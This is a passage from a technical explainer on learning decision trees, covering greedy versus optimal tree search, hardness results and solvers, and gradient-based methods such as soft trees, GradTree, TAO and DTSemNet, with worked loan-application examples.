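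Orfanos also tried a cruder way to shrink the tree, by removing every path that the policy never takes during a set of test episodes. This can make the tree much smaller because networks tend to use few of the possible combinations. But the smaller tree is no longer guaranteed to match the network in states that the test episodes did not include.

Even a tree that nobody can read may be useful for automated checking. Chang and colleagues used their trees for formal verification, which means proving by computation that a model has a stated property on every input in a given set. Verifying the tree was up to twice as fast as verifying the original network for cart-pole, and up to 21 times as fast for mountain-car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. These are two small benchmark problems, but they show that ease of checking and ease of reading are separate advantages. The same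 equivalence also means a very small network can be about as readable as a tree, as in the loan example.

### Trees that test learned concepts

A decision tree's size is a secondary problem when its inputs have no readable meaning. In a tree that classifies photographs of animals, a test on one pixel checks a fixed position in the frame. If the camera moves slightly, a different part of the animal falls on that position, and the photograph may follow another path through the tree even though the animal has not changed.

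One remedy is to give the tree better features, such as the object descriptions that Kohler and colleagues used for Atari games. In the table-tennis game Pong, these reduce the state to 20 numbers, and a test on the ball's position makes sense to anyone who has played the game. But something has to extract these features first, and for a robot with a camera, that would usually be a neural network.

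Concept-based trees make this division explicit. A network scores a photograph of a bird on several named concepts, such as "red breast" or "long bill", and the tree tests those scores. Neural-backed decision trees keep most of an image-recognition network and replace its last layer with a tree. At each node, the model compares the network's internal representation with learned patterns and takes the branch that matches best. People may label a branch "animal" or "vehicle" after looking at the classes below it. Such a label is a hypothesis about what the node detects, like the claim that a unit in a network detects wheels.

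Whether a reader can tell what a learned feature measures depends on how the network computes it. In another method, Orfanos trained axis-aligned trees on the original inputs and the weighted sums from a network's first hidden layer. A test on one of these sums is an oblique split, so a reader can write it out in terms of the original inputs. A feature from a deeper layer has no single formula of this kind, because its coefficients depend on which earlier units are active. Writing it out in full would require the construction from the loan example, which can have an enormous number of paths.

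When a decision tree's inputs are concept scores from a neural network, exact statements about the tree apply only to the scores. A program can prove that the tree never classifies a bird as a robin unless the "red breast" score is above 0.5, but a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the bird has a red breast. The network might have learned to respond to garden feeders, which often appear in photographs of robins. The smallest change that would alter the output is also harder to interpret, because it is a change in the scores, and there may be no photograph that would produce the new combination of scores.

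The tree helps a person find some errors. If a birdwatcher sees that the model gave a high "red breast" score to a brown bird, they can correct the score and follow the tree again to see whether the classification changes. They still won't know why the network got the score wrong, or which other photographs would cause the same error.

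## Why is the best tree hard to find?

A small tree has few tests, but there are very many ways to choose them. Suppose a bank records ten yes-or-no features for each applicant and wants a full tree of depth two, with one test at the root and one on each branch. It has ten choices for the root and nine for each branch, because repeating the root's test there would achieve nothing. Depth three adds four tests with eight choices each, and depth four adds eight more with seven choices each.

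| Depth | Tests in the tree | Ways to place them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 × 9² = 810 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 × 9² × 8⁴ = 3,317,760 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 × 9² × 8⁴ × 7⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ |

The outputs at the leaves don't add to the count, because the majority class always gives the fewest errors on the training data.

Numerical features make the search larger, because a thousand applicants with different incomes allow 999 different income tests. One dataset from the large comparison in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) has eight diabetes-related measurements for 768 people. Even with at most ten thresholds per measurement, there are 73 possible tests, which can be arranged in a full tree of depth three in up to 9.6 × 10¹² ways. Many of those trees contain a redundant test, because the result of one test can determine the result of another on the same measurement.

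### What the hardness proofs say

Most papers on the subject cite *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976), which proves the result in its title. The paper starts with a set of objects and a set of yes-or-no tests, and defines the best tree as the one that identifies every object with the fewest tests on average. Accuracy is not a criterion, because every tree considered identifies all the objects correctly.

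The proof relies on a puzzle already known to be hard: given some objects and a list of groups of three, can we pick groups so that each object is in exactly one of them? Hyafil and Rivest considered trees that identify an unknown object using one test for each group ("is it one of these three?") and one for each object. The tree with the fewest tests on average would test groups that don't overlap, then identify the object within its group. A tree with an average that low exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding the best tree would also solve the puzzle.

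Later proofs come closer to learning from data. The 1976 result concerns trees whose tests can involve more than one feature and that must fit a dataset perfectly, as Koch, Strassle and Tan noted in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023). They studied a learner that can get the correct output for any input it chooses and may return a tree with a few errors. Even with this freedom, finding a tree of the smallest possible size is NP-hard. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this result to trees that may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor.

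Some versions of the problem are easier. Mehta and Raghavan showed how to take a function given in certain compact forms and build a tree that approximates it as closely as desired and is no larger than the smallest tree that computes it exactly. Their method takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case when the tree may grow with the problem. If the depth is fixed at three, a program can find the best tree in polynomial time by trying every one. Such a tree has seven tests, so with k features there are at most k⁷ ways to place them. But for 300 features, k⁷ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so finding the best tree in practice takes a better method.

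### Where greedy induction goes wrong

Greedy induction avoids this search, but it can fail when two features matter only in combination.

Suppose a bank wants to flag applications in which the applicant's statement about having a job disagrees with the tax record. An application needs a flag if exactly one of the two answers is "yes", a rule known as exclusive or. The bank has eight past applications and a record of whether each arrived on a weekend, which is irrelevant to the flag.

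| Applicant claims a job | Tax record shows a job | Weekend | Needs a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |

Half of the applications need a flag, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. A split on the applicant's claim produces two groups of four, each with two applications to flag, and the impurity stays at 0.5. A split on the tax record gives the same result. By chance, three of the four weekend applications need a flag, compared with one of the other four. Splitting on the weekend lowers the impurity to 0.375, so CART puts that test at the root.

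With a depth limit of two, CART then tests the claim on both branches and misclassifies two of the eight applications. A tree with the claim at the root and the tax record on both branches classifies all eight correctly with the same number of tests. Without a depth limit, CART also tests the tax record and builds a tree with five tests and six leaves. This tree fits all eight applications but doesn't match the rule. For example, it flags every weekend applicant who truthfully reports having no job. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, it misclassifies a quarter of new applications. Pruning doesn't help, because it removes branches from the bottom and the bad test is at the top.

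More data would shrink the accidental advantage of the weekend test. But if all combinations are equally common, it would not give the two relevant features any advantage. With 98 irrelevant features added, the choice of root would be almost random among all 100 features.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) proved in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedy tree does barely better than guessing while their own method, described below, is almost always right. Garey and Graham proved in 1974 that greedy splitting can also be inefficient, needing arbitrarily many times more tests on average than the best procedure, even when all objects are equally likely. It performs quite well when every possible way of dividing the objects is available as a test, but real features offer only some of those divisions.

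Greedy induction is more reliable when each relevant feature is useful by itself. For example, if applicants are approved when they have a steady income or a guarantor, splitting on either feature lowers the impurity. This rule is monotone, meaning that gaining either feature never turns an approval into a refusal.

Blanc, Lange and Tan studied a related greedy method in *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019). At each node, it tests the most influential feature, meaning the one that most often changes the output when its value changes. When a rule is monotone and all inputs are equally common, splitting on this feature also lowers the impurity most. They proved that if some tree of size s computes a rule exactly, the greedy method can approximate the rule to any fixed accuracy with a tree of size at most about s raised to a multiple of log s. For some rules, the greedy tree needs nearly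 that many nodes. The guarantee is stronger for monotone rules, but even then the greedy tree's size can grow faster than any fixed power of s.

In the bank's example, the claim and the tax record have the greatest possible influence and the weekend has none, so this method would choose correctly. But measuring influence requires comparing applications that differ in only one feature, and past records rarely contain enough such pairs when there are many features.

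Another remedy is lookahead, which scores a split by the impurity after the next split as well. One step of lookahead solves the exclusive-or example. It fails on the version with three features, in which an application needs a flag if an odd number of answers are "yes". No two of those tests lower the impurity either. Each extra step also makes the search much slower.

In 1995 experiments by Murthy and Salzberg, cited by Babbar and colleagues, lookahead sometimes produced a substantially worse tree than ordinary greedy induction. Lookahead still selects splits for low impurity one or two levels down, which doesn't guarantee few errors in the finished tree. Two splits that make the groups slightly purer may leave examples that are harder to separate.

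### Searching for the best tree

Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) searched for the best tree with integer programming, which describes a problem using whole-number variables and linear constraints so that a general-purpose solver can search for the solution. For a tree, one variable can record whether a given node tests a given feature, and another whether a given example ends in a given leaf. The solver chooses all the tests together, so the choice of root can depend on the tests near the leaves. But the number of variables grows with the number of examples. According to van der Linden and colleagues, this restricted the 2017 analysis to datasets of 100 examples or trees of depth two, and on larger problems the solver did not reach a proven optimum.

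Newer solvers are faster because they use the structure of trees. Once the root is fixed, each branch has its own examples, and a program can find the best subtree for each branch separately. Let E(D, d) be the smallest number of errors that a tree of depth d can make on a set of examples D. Then

E(D, d) = min [E(D₁, d − 1) + E(D₀, d − 1)],

where the minimum runs over all tests, and D₁ and D₀ are the examples that pass and fail the test. At depth 0, E is the number of examples outside the majority class.

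For ten features and depth four, the program no longer has to compare 1.9 × 10¹³ complete trees. Multiplying the 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 sequences of four tests by the eight possible results of the first three gives 40,320 cases. Many of these are duplicates, because testing income and then debt leads to the same applicants as testing debt and then income. If the program stores and reuses each answer, 6,720 cases remain.

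This approach, called dynamic programming, is also a standard way to solve decision processes. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) recasts the search for a classification tree as a decision process, then applies dynamic programming. The computation still grows exponentially with depth. For the 73 tests in the diabetes data, the same count gives up to 35 million cases at depth four and 14 trillion at depth eight.

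Solvers therefore also use bounds to rule out groups of trees without examining them. GOSDT (Lin et al., 2020) minimises the errors plus a penalty for each leaf. MurTree (Demirović et al., 2022) limits the number of nodes instead and has a fast routine for subtrees of depth two.

Babbar and colleagues describe the bounds that GOSDT starts with. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, and sets the penalty so that each leaf counts as much as two errors.

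1. A split on income gives a group of 39 borrowers with 38 defaulters, and a group of 61 with two. If both groups become leaves, the tree has three errors and two leaves, so it costs 3 + 4 = 7. The best tree with income at the root therefore costs at most 7.
2. A split on age gives two groups of 50, with 22 and 18 defaulters. As leaves, they would cost 24 and 20.
3. Splitting either group further requires at least two leaves, which cost 4 even if they contain no errors. Neither group can therefore cost less than 4.
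4. Every tree with age at the root costs at least 4 + 4 = 8. Since this is more than 7, the solver discards all of them.

With ten features and depth four, this one comparison rules out a tenth of the possible trees, about 1.9 trillion. The bound is weaker when the leaf penalty is small. If the penalty is half an error per leaf, the income tree has a penalized error of at most 4 and the lower bound for age is 2, so the solver has to search further. If it then finds that the best subtree for one age group has a penalized error of 3.5, the total for age is at least 4.5, which exceeds 4, so the solver can skip the other group.

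Another bound lets a solver skip some thresholds on numerical features. Removing 20 examples from a dataset can lower the smallest possible number of errors by at most 20. For the same reason, moving a threshold past 20 examples can save at most 20 errors. Suppose the best tree so far makes 40 errors, and the best tree with a certain income threshold at the root makes 60. Moving that threshold past 20 or fewer applicants still leaves at least 40 errors, so the solver can skip every threshold in that range. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) report in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* that the solver ConTree uses this kind of reasoning to find optimal trees of depth four on medium-sized numerical datasets. An earlier solver, Quant-BnB, was limited to depth three.

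### Stopping early

Proving that a tree is optimal can take much longer than finding a good one, and some solvers produce little of use if they stop early. ConTree fully optimises the left branch of a split before it starts on the right, so Kiossou and colleagues point out that an interrupted run may leave a lopsided tree that is worse than one built greedily.

Their own program starts with the splits that have the best Gini scores. It then tries trees that depart from this ranking in one place, then in more places, and covers every tree if it has enough time. In their experiments with time limits, it gave better results than ConTree on medium-sized datasets at depths four and five. *Literati* (2026) describes another search that aims to find good trees early and still guarantees finding the best tree in the end.

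SPLIT, a method by Babbar and colleagues, gives up that guarantee. They had found that near-optimal trees tend to use the greedy choice near the leaves but not near the root. SPLIT therefore tries all combinations of tests in the top levels and completes each candidate greedily. It then keeps the best candidate's top levels and replaces the greedy subtrees below them with optimal ones. In the exclusive-or example, it would try the claim at the root, add the tax record greedily, and find the perfect tree.

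For trees of depth five, Babbar and colleagues searched the top two levels in this way. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, and their trees performed similarly on new data. A variant called LicketySPLIT, which searches one level at a time, usually took about one second. SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT when the penalty is so high that the best tree has very few leaves, but in those cases both finish in about a second. Babbar and colleagues also proved that SPLIT never does worse on the training data, counting both errors and leaves, than an entropy-based greedy tree under the same limits. Earlier lookahead methods had no such guarantee because they optimised impurity instead.

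### How much better are optimal trees?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Bertsimas and Dunn reported a gain of one to two percentage points over CART, while others found that CART did better. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to depth limits. Papers that proposed optimal solvers usually limited CART to the same depth as the optimal trees, while papers that favoured other methods usually let CART grow without a depth limit.

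Their own comparison covered 109 public datasets with two classes and between 250 and 100,000 examples. They gave both methods the same yes-or-no features and used cross-validation to choose the size of each tree. With equal depth limits, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate on new data at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. All three differences were statistically significant. Gains on individual datasets can be larger than these averages, and Babbar and colleagues cite a gap of as much as 10 points on some datasets in the MurTree paper.

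Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. On electricity price data, with 10,000 training examples for both, CART needed more than a hundred leaves to match an optimal tree with eight.

Extra data didn't close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. Van der Linden and colleagues generated examples from random trees of depth three, so they knew the right answer. With more than 1,000 examples, both CART and the optimal method reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves on average where eight were enough. When CART was limited to depth three, its accuracy levelled off at 98%, because more examples didn't change its greedy choices.

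A greedy tree's extra size is mainly a problem for people who want to read the whole tree, and may matter little to someone who follows a single decision. In another study from 1995, Murthy and Salzberg compared greedy trees with the known trees that had generated the data. The average path in the greedy trees was almost as short as possible, but the longest path was about twice as long as necessary.

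Part of the optimal trees' advantage comes from minimising errors directly. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees predicted better when the solver minimised errors than when it minimised Gini impurity or entropy, while CART predicted better with the impurity measures. Unlike CART, a solver that considers the whole tree can find splits that will be useful later without using impurity.

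Tuning the size of optimal trees also matters. When their size wasn't tuned, they overfitted small datasets and did worse than CART at the same depth, but after tuning they were more robust than CART to errors in the training data. Studies that skip tuning can therefore make optimal trees look worse than they are.

Running time depends heavily on the tree's depth. These are approximate times from the same study for one solver, STreeD, on artificial data with 300 yes-or-no features.

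| Depth | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| 3 | Seconds | Minutes | Minutes |
| 4 | Minutes | Over two hours | Over two hours |

Numerical features are harder to handle when they aren't first converted to yes-or-no features. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated part of the comparison without this conversion, and ConTree did not finish within 24 hours on 17 of the 109 datasets. On the rest, optimal trees were ahead by 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, but neither difference was statistically significant.

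For ordinary classification, better search mostly makes trees smaller. At a fixed depth it adds one or two points of accuracy on average, and greedy induction can gain about as much by growing a larger tree. If a neural network beats a proven optimal tree of depth four by ten points, no tree of that depth with the same kind of test makes fewer training errors, so the gap must come from something other than the search, such as the depth limit, the kind of test used at each node, or overfitting.

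The cart-pole tree trained without a network to copy fell much further short of the best one, but the solvers described here could not have made up that difference by themselves, because they need a fixed set of examples with correct outputs. The measured gains also may not carry over to oblique trees. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) instead use gradient descent to adjust all the tests in a tree together. This gives up the proof of optimality but can be used when there is no fixed dataset.

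## Why can gradient descent not train a decision tree directly?

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a model according to how the loss would change if that number went up slightly. This usually gives a useful direction for a weight in a neural network, but slightly raising a threshold in a decision tree usually doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting it.

Suppose a bank's tree tests whether an applicant earns more than $32,000, and the two past borrowers closest to this threshold earn $31,000 and $34,000. Moving the threshold between those incomes doesn't change any borrower's branch, so the loss stays the same and its derivative is zero. If the threshold rises past $34,000, one borrower changes branches and the loss may jump, but the slope is zero on either side of the jump, so gradient descent has nothing to follow.

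The choice of feature is also discrete. A program can number the features, say 1 for income and 2 for age, but it can't move gradually from one to the other because there is no feature 1.5. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) describes both obstacles and a simpler one. A leaf holds the name of a class, which a program can't adjust slightly, but giving each leaf a probability for every class solves that problem.

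Even with a useful gradient, a tree would be awkward to train, because changing a split near the root changes which examples reach every node below it. In a network, a small change to an early weight alters the inputs to later layers only slightly, whereas a split sends each example entirely one way or the other. In the exclusive-or example, CART's tree of depth two tests the weekend at the root and the applicant's claim on both branches, and makes two errors. Putting the claim at the root is a step towards a perfect tree, but it raises the number of errors to four until the lower tests change as well.

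### Soft splits

A soft tree avoids the zero derivatives by sending every input down both branches with probabilities. The probability of going right at a node is

p = σ(β(w·x + b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights w say how much each feature counts, b sets the threshold, and β controls how sharply the probability rises from 0 to 1. Every feature has a weight, so the choice of feature becomes continuous too. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

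For a test on one feature with weight 1, the gradient of p with respect to the threshold has size β × p × (1 − p). The table shows this size for an input 0.1 above the threshold.

| β | p | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |

Raising β from 1 to 10 strengthens the gradient because the test becomes more sensitive. At β = 100, the gradient almost vanishes because the input lies on the flat part of the curve. An input only 0.01 above the threshold would still give a gradient of about 19.7, so a sharp test gets almost all of its training signal from the few examples close to its threshold. As β grows further, fewer and fewer examples provide any signal.

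A soft test's gradient can nearly vanish even at a moderate β. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) found that some nodes got stuck sending almost every input to one side. If p is 0.999 for every input, p × (1 − p) is about 0.001, so gradient descent barely changes the test. The other branch receives a thousandth of each example's weight, so it learns little that would make it worth using.

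Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for lopsided nodes. Let α be the average probability of going right at a node, with each example weighted by its probability of reaching that node. The penalty for the node is

−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)),

where λ sets its strength. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69λ for an even split and 2.31λ for a node that sends 99% of the weight one way.

The penalty is based on the assumption that balanced splits are better, which is less likely to hold lower in the tree. A node near the leaves may have to separate a common class from a rare one, and forcing an even split there would put many examples on the wrong side. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved the penalty with each level. Lower nodes also receive few examples from each training batch, which makes their estimates of α noisy, so they averaged those estimates over more batches. Both changes improved accuracy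 on new data.

The penalty doesn't address the dependence of lower nodes on upper ones. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained soft trees to copy a network that controlled a heat pump. Training all the nodes at once was sometimes unstable, especially in deeper trees, so the researchers trained one node at a time and kept it fixed while they trained the nodes below. This removed the instability, and with enough nodes the trees earned rewards closer to the network's than full trees of the same size did. The test covered only 14 days in one building. Fixing the upper nodes early also brings back the main weakness of greedy induction, because the root can no longer adapt to the tests below it.

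### Why hardening loses accuracy

A soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary one, since every leaf contributes to every output. Hardening makes each test a yes-or-no decision, but it can change the predictions.

Suppose a soft test sends an applicant right with probability 0.55. The right leaf gives a 40% chance of default and the left leaf gives 80%. The soft tree's estimate is 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 80% = 58%, so it predicts a default. After hardening, the applicant goes only to the right leaf, and the tree predicts repayment.

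The effect grows with depth. If an input passes five tests and takes the more likely branch with probability 0.9 each time, it reaches the most likely leaf with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The other leaves supply the remaining 41% of the output, which hardening removes. Frosst and Hinton used only the most likely leaf for their predictions, and found that averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate.

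To turn a trained soft tree into an axis-aligned one, Van Puyvelde and colleagues kept only the feature with the largest weight at each node. If a test had weighted income at 0.5 and debt at −0.4, the finished test would use only income, even though the soft tree had been trained using both.

A 2026 paper by Panda and colleagues reports results for adaptive neural trees, an unusual kind of soft tree with small neural networks at its nodes. Hardening these trees lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across eight datasets, with no loss on two of them and a 7.8-point loss on another. On the satellite data, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.6 points to 13.5, which suggests that hardening ruined some trees and left others almost unchanged. There was no loss on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, but those trees had only two decision nodes on average, so there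 was little to harden.

### Hard tests with approximate gradients

GradTree keeps its tests hard throughout training and uses a soft test only to calculate the gradient. During training, each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature, so a full tree of depth five with 20 features has 31 × 20 = 620 of each. In the finished tree, each of the 31 tests uses only one feature and one threshold.

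To make a prediction, the program picks the feature with the highest score at each node and compares its value with the threshold stored for that feature, which gives exactly 0 or 1. To calculate the gradient, the program skips the two steps that have no useful derivative, which are picking the highest score and rounding the test's result to 0 or 1. This is called a straight-through gradient. For example, if an input is 0.1 above the threshold, the test gives 1, but the program uses the slope of a soft test with β = 1, which is about 0.25.

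The same method lets a node change which feature it tests. Suppose income has a share of 0.6 at a node and debt has 0.4. The tree tests only income, but the program also calculates whether a larger share for debt would reduce the loss. If it would, the program raises debt's score. Once that score exceeds income's, the node tests debt instead, using debt's own threshold.

However, the slope belongs to a different function from the one that makes the predictions, so a step that should reduce the loss may increase it. GradTree limits the mismatch by first turning the scores into shares that are mostly zero. This worked better than making a soft choice of feature gradually harder during training. The average macro F1 score was 0.771 against 0.759 on datasets with two classes, and 0.699 against 0.601 on those with more. Macro F1 weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1.

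Marton and colleagues compared GradTree with four other methods, including CART, on 22 datasets with two classes and 14 with more.

| | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on which GradTree came first | 13 of 22 | 5 of 14 |
| Datasets on which CART came first | 6 of 22 | 8 of 14 |
| GradTree's average shortfall from the best method | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| CART's average shortfall from the best method | 3.5% | 4.0% |

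One of GradTree's largest gains over CART came on records of heart-attack patients, where it scored 0.658 and CART scored 0.555, although both scores varied by about 0.11 between runs. CART did best on datasets with many features and classes. Marton and colleagues attributed this to GradTree's encoding, which adds numbers at every node for each extra feature and at every leaf for each extra class. GradTree's finished trees were similar in size to CART's, with 54 nodes against 67 on datasets with two classes and 86 against 76 on datasets with more. GradTree took 35 seconds to train on average, and CART took less than one.

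In the same comparison, GradTree usually beat optimal trees from a solver called DL8.5. But the researchers had to sort numerical features into five bins for the solver, which could only handle trees up to depth four. The result therefore doesn't show that gradient descent finds better trees than exact search when both have the same features and depth limit.

### Improving one level at a time

Tree alternating optimisation (TAO) also keeps hard tests but doesn't need their derivatives. It starts with a complete tree, either from CART or with random tests, and improves it repeatedly (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, 2018).

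1. Give each leaf the majority class of the examples that reach it.
2. At each of the lowest tests, work out what the tree would predict for every example there if it went left, and if it went right.
3. Ignore the examples for which both branches are right or both are wrong, because a new test at this node can't change the number of errors they cause.
4. Choose the test that sends as many of the remaining examples as possible to the branch that classifies them correctly.
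5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 one level higher, up to the root, then start again at the leaves. Stop when the errors no longer fall.

Nodes at the same depth receive different examples, so a program can improve all of them at the same time.

In the exclusive-or example, two leaves of CART's tree each hold one application that needs a flag and one that doesn't, so their outputs are arbitrary. Suppose the weekday branch flags applicants who claim a job and the weekend branch flags those who don't. The tree then makes two errors. When TAO reaches the root, it compares the two branches on every kind of application.

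| Applicant claims a job | Tax record shows a job | Needs a flag | Weekday branch | Weekend branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |

The weekday branch is right whenever the tax record shows no job, and the weekend branch is right whenever it shows one. TAO therefore puts the tax record at the root, and the tree classifies all eight applications correctly. If the two tied leaves had the opposite outputs, the weekday branch would never flag anyone and the weekend branch would flag everyone. No change at a single level would then reduce the errors, so TAO would stop with two applications misclassified. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali do not guarantee how close TAO comes to the best tree.

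In step 4, a program can find the best axis-aligned test by trying every feature and threshold. One pass over the tree takes about as much work as growing a CART tree of the same size. For an oblique split, finding the weighted sum with the fewest errors is NP-hard, as *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) explains, so TAO minimises a smoother loss that approximates the number of errors. A penalty on the weights can push many of them to zero, so that each oblique test uses only a few features. Some branches may stop receiving examples, and TAO removes them at the end.

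*An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) tested TAO on 20 classification and 7 regression datasets. The baselines included CART, its relatives C5.0 and GUIDE, and the optimal trees of Bertsimas and Dunn. TAO was the most accurate on most datasets, with both axis-aligned and oblique splits, and its lead over other oblique methods grew on larger and more complex data. The group that developed TAO ran the study, and it took the results for optimal trees from the original paper instead of rerunning the solver.

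Another group's results are more modest. Panda and colleagues reproduce figures that Costa and colleagues published in 2024 for trees of depth four or less. In those figures, TAO was on average 1.5 percentage points more accurate than CART across 14 datasets. Without one dataset of handwritten digits, where TAO led by 11.4 points, its average lead was 0.8 points.

TAO may still not find the best oblique tree. In the experiments in *Flexible Modeling and Multitask Learning using Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (2022), soft trees usually needed less depth than oblique trees trained with TAO. The paper suggests this is because gradient descent adjusts the whole tree together, while TAO searches locally. But a soft tree can also blend the outputs of several leaves, so it may need less depth even if both methods search equally well.

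### Writing a tree as a neural network

Any network of relu units can be rewritten as an oblique tree, usually a very large one. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*. Their method, DTSemNet, writes an oblique tree as a small relu network that always selects the same leaf as the tree, then trains the network with ordinary gradient descent. Each adjustable weight in the network is also a weight in one of the tree's tests, so a program can convert the trained network back into a tree exactly.

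Take a tree for loan applications, with income I and debt D in tens of thousands of dollars. It approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than $30,000. It refers the others to a clerk if their debt is below $50,000, and refuses them if it isn't. The two tests are whether these sums are positive:

z₁ = I − D − 3

z₂ = 5 − D

The network computes relu(z₁), relu(−z₁), relu(z₂) and relu(−z₂). Each leaf's score is the sum of the terms that don't contradict its path. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $20,000 has z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 3.

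| Leaf | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | relu(z₁) + relu(z₂) + relu(−z₂) | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Refer to a clerk | relu(−z₁) + relu(z₂) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Refuse | relu(−z₁) + relu(−z₂) | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The leaf "refer" has the highest score and is also the leaf the tree selects. The correct leaf always scores highest because it keeps every positive term, and every other leaf loses at least one.

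These scores depend on how far the input is from each threshold, unlike the result of a hard test. If the right answer is "approve", gradient descent can raise z₁. As z₁ rises from −2 to 0, the score for "refer" falls from 5 to 3, where it equals the score for "approve". Above 0, "approve" has the highest score. The gradient is useful throughout, even though the tree's decision changes only once.

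In their 2026 paper, Panda and colleagues compared DTSemNet with TAO and with Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), which use straight-through gradients to train oblique trees. On each of eight classification datasets, all three methods used trees of the same depth, and DTSemNet was the most accurate. Its accuracy was on average 1.4 percentage points higher than DGT's and 1.0 points higher than TAO's.

| Dataset | Depth | DTSemNet | DGT | TAO |
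|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 4 | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| Connect4 (board positions) | 8 | 82.0% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Letter (printed capitals) | 10 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 87.4% |

The lead over DGT is evidence that straight-through gradients reduce accuracy somewhat, since the two methods train the same kind of tree. But the figures for DGT and TAO come from earlier papers, so a one-point difference could partly reflect different tuning. Panda and colleagues could not run TAO themselves because its code was not public.

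For classification, DTSemNet's gradient is exact for the network's scores. But the loss is still a smooth substitute for the number of errors, as it is for an ordinary network, and training can end in a local optimum. Someone also has to choose the tree's shape and each leaf's class before training.

Regression is harder because the output comes from a linear formula in the selected leaf, and selecting a leaf is again a step with no useful derivative. The 2024 version of DTSemNet used a straight-through gradient for this step. Panda and colleagues later showed how this gradient can lead training to a wrong solution. They generated data from a random tree, copied the tree without the weights of its root test, and tried to recover those weights. Straight-through training settled on the wrong weights, even though the rest of the tree was already correct.

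The 2026 version begins by mixing the outputs of the four highest-scoring leaves, then gradually reduces the number of leaves to one. On data from CT scans, this lowered the typical error from 1.45 to 1.09, compared with 1.16 for TAO. It also spread the examples over more leaves, with 20 leaves receiving more than 180 examples each, compared with only eight under straight-through training.

Panda and colleagues call this method approximation-free because the gradient at every stage matches the function the model is computing. But that function is a partly soft tree while several leaves contribute. Once only one leaf contributes, the tests no longer receive a gradient, so the program freezes them and adjusts only the leaf formulas. The tests in the finished tree are therefore the ones that worked best for a mixture of leaves, which is a milder form of the hardening problem.

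### How much of the training gap closes

GradTree and the axis-aligned version of TAO produce trees that test one feature at each node, as CART does. Their average gains over CART are small, and GradTree falls behind on datasets with many classes. There may be little room for improvement, since van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were only one to two points more accurate than CART at the same depth.

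DTSemNet and DGT return oblique trees, whose gains over CART are much larger. On MNIST, DTSemNet reached 96.2% accuracy and CART 85.6%. Most of this difference probably comes from the tests, because a weighted sum of many pixels carries far more information than a single pixel. These sums also make the tree much harder to read. A full tree of depth eight has 255 tests, and with 780 pixels per test it contains almost 200,000 weights. TAO's penalty can reduce the number of weights, but a reader still has to make sense of each remaining sum.

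Gradient-based training also makes it possible to use decision trees in methods designed for neural networks, an advantage that accuracy on fixed datasets doesn't measure. *GRANDE* (2023) uses gradients to train ensembles of GradTree's trees together, and Marton uses them in SYMPOL to train a single tree by reinforcement learning.

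## Why does a single tree overfit, and what does that cost in accuracy?

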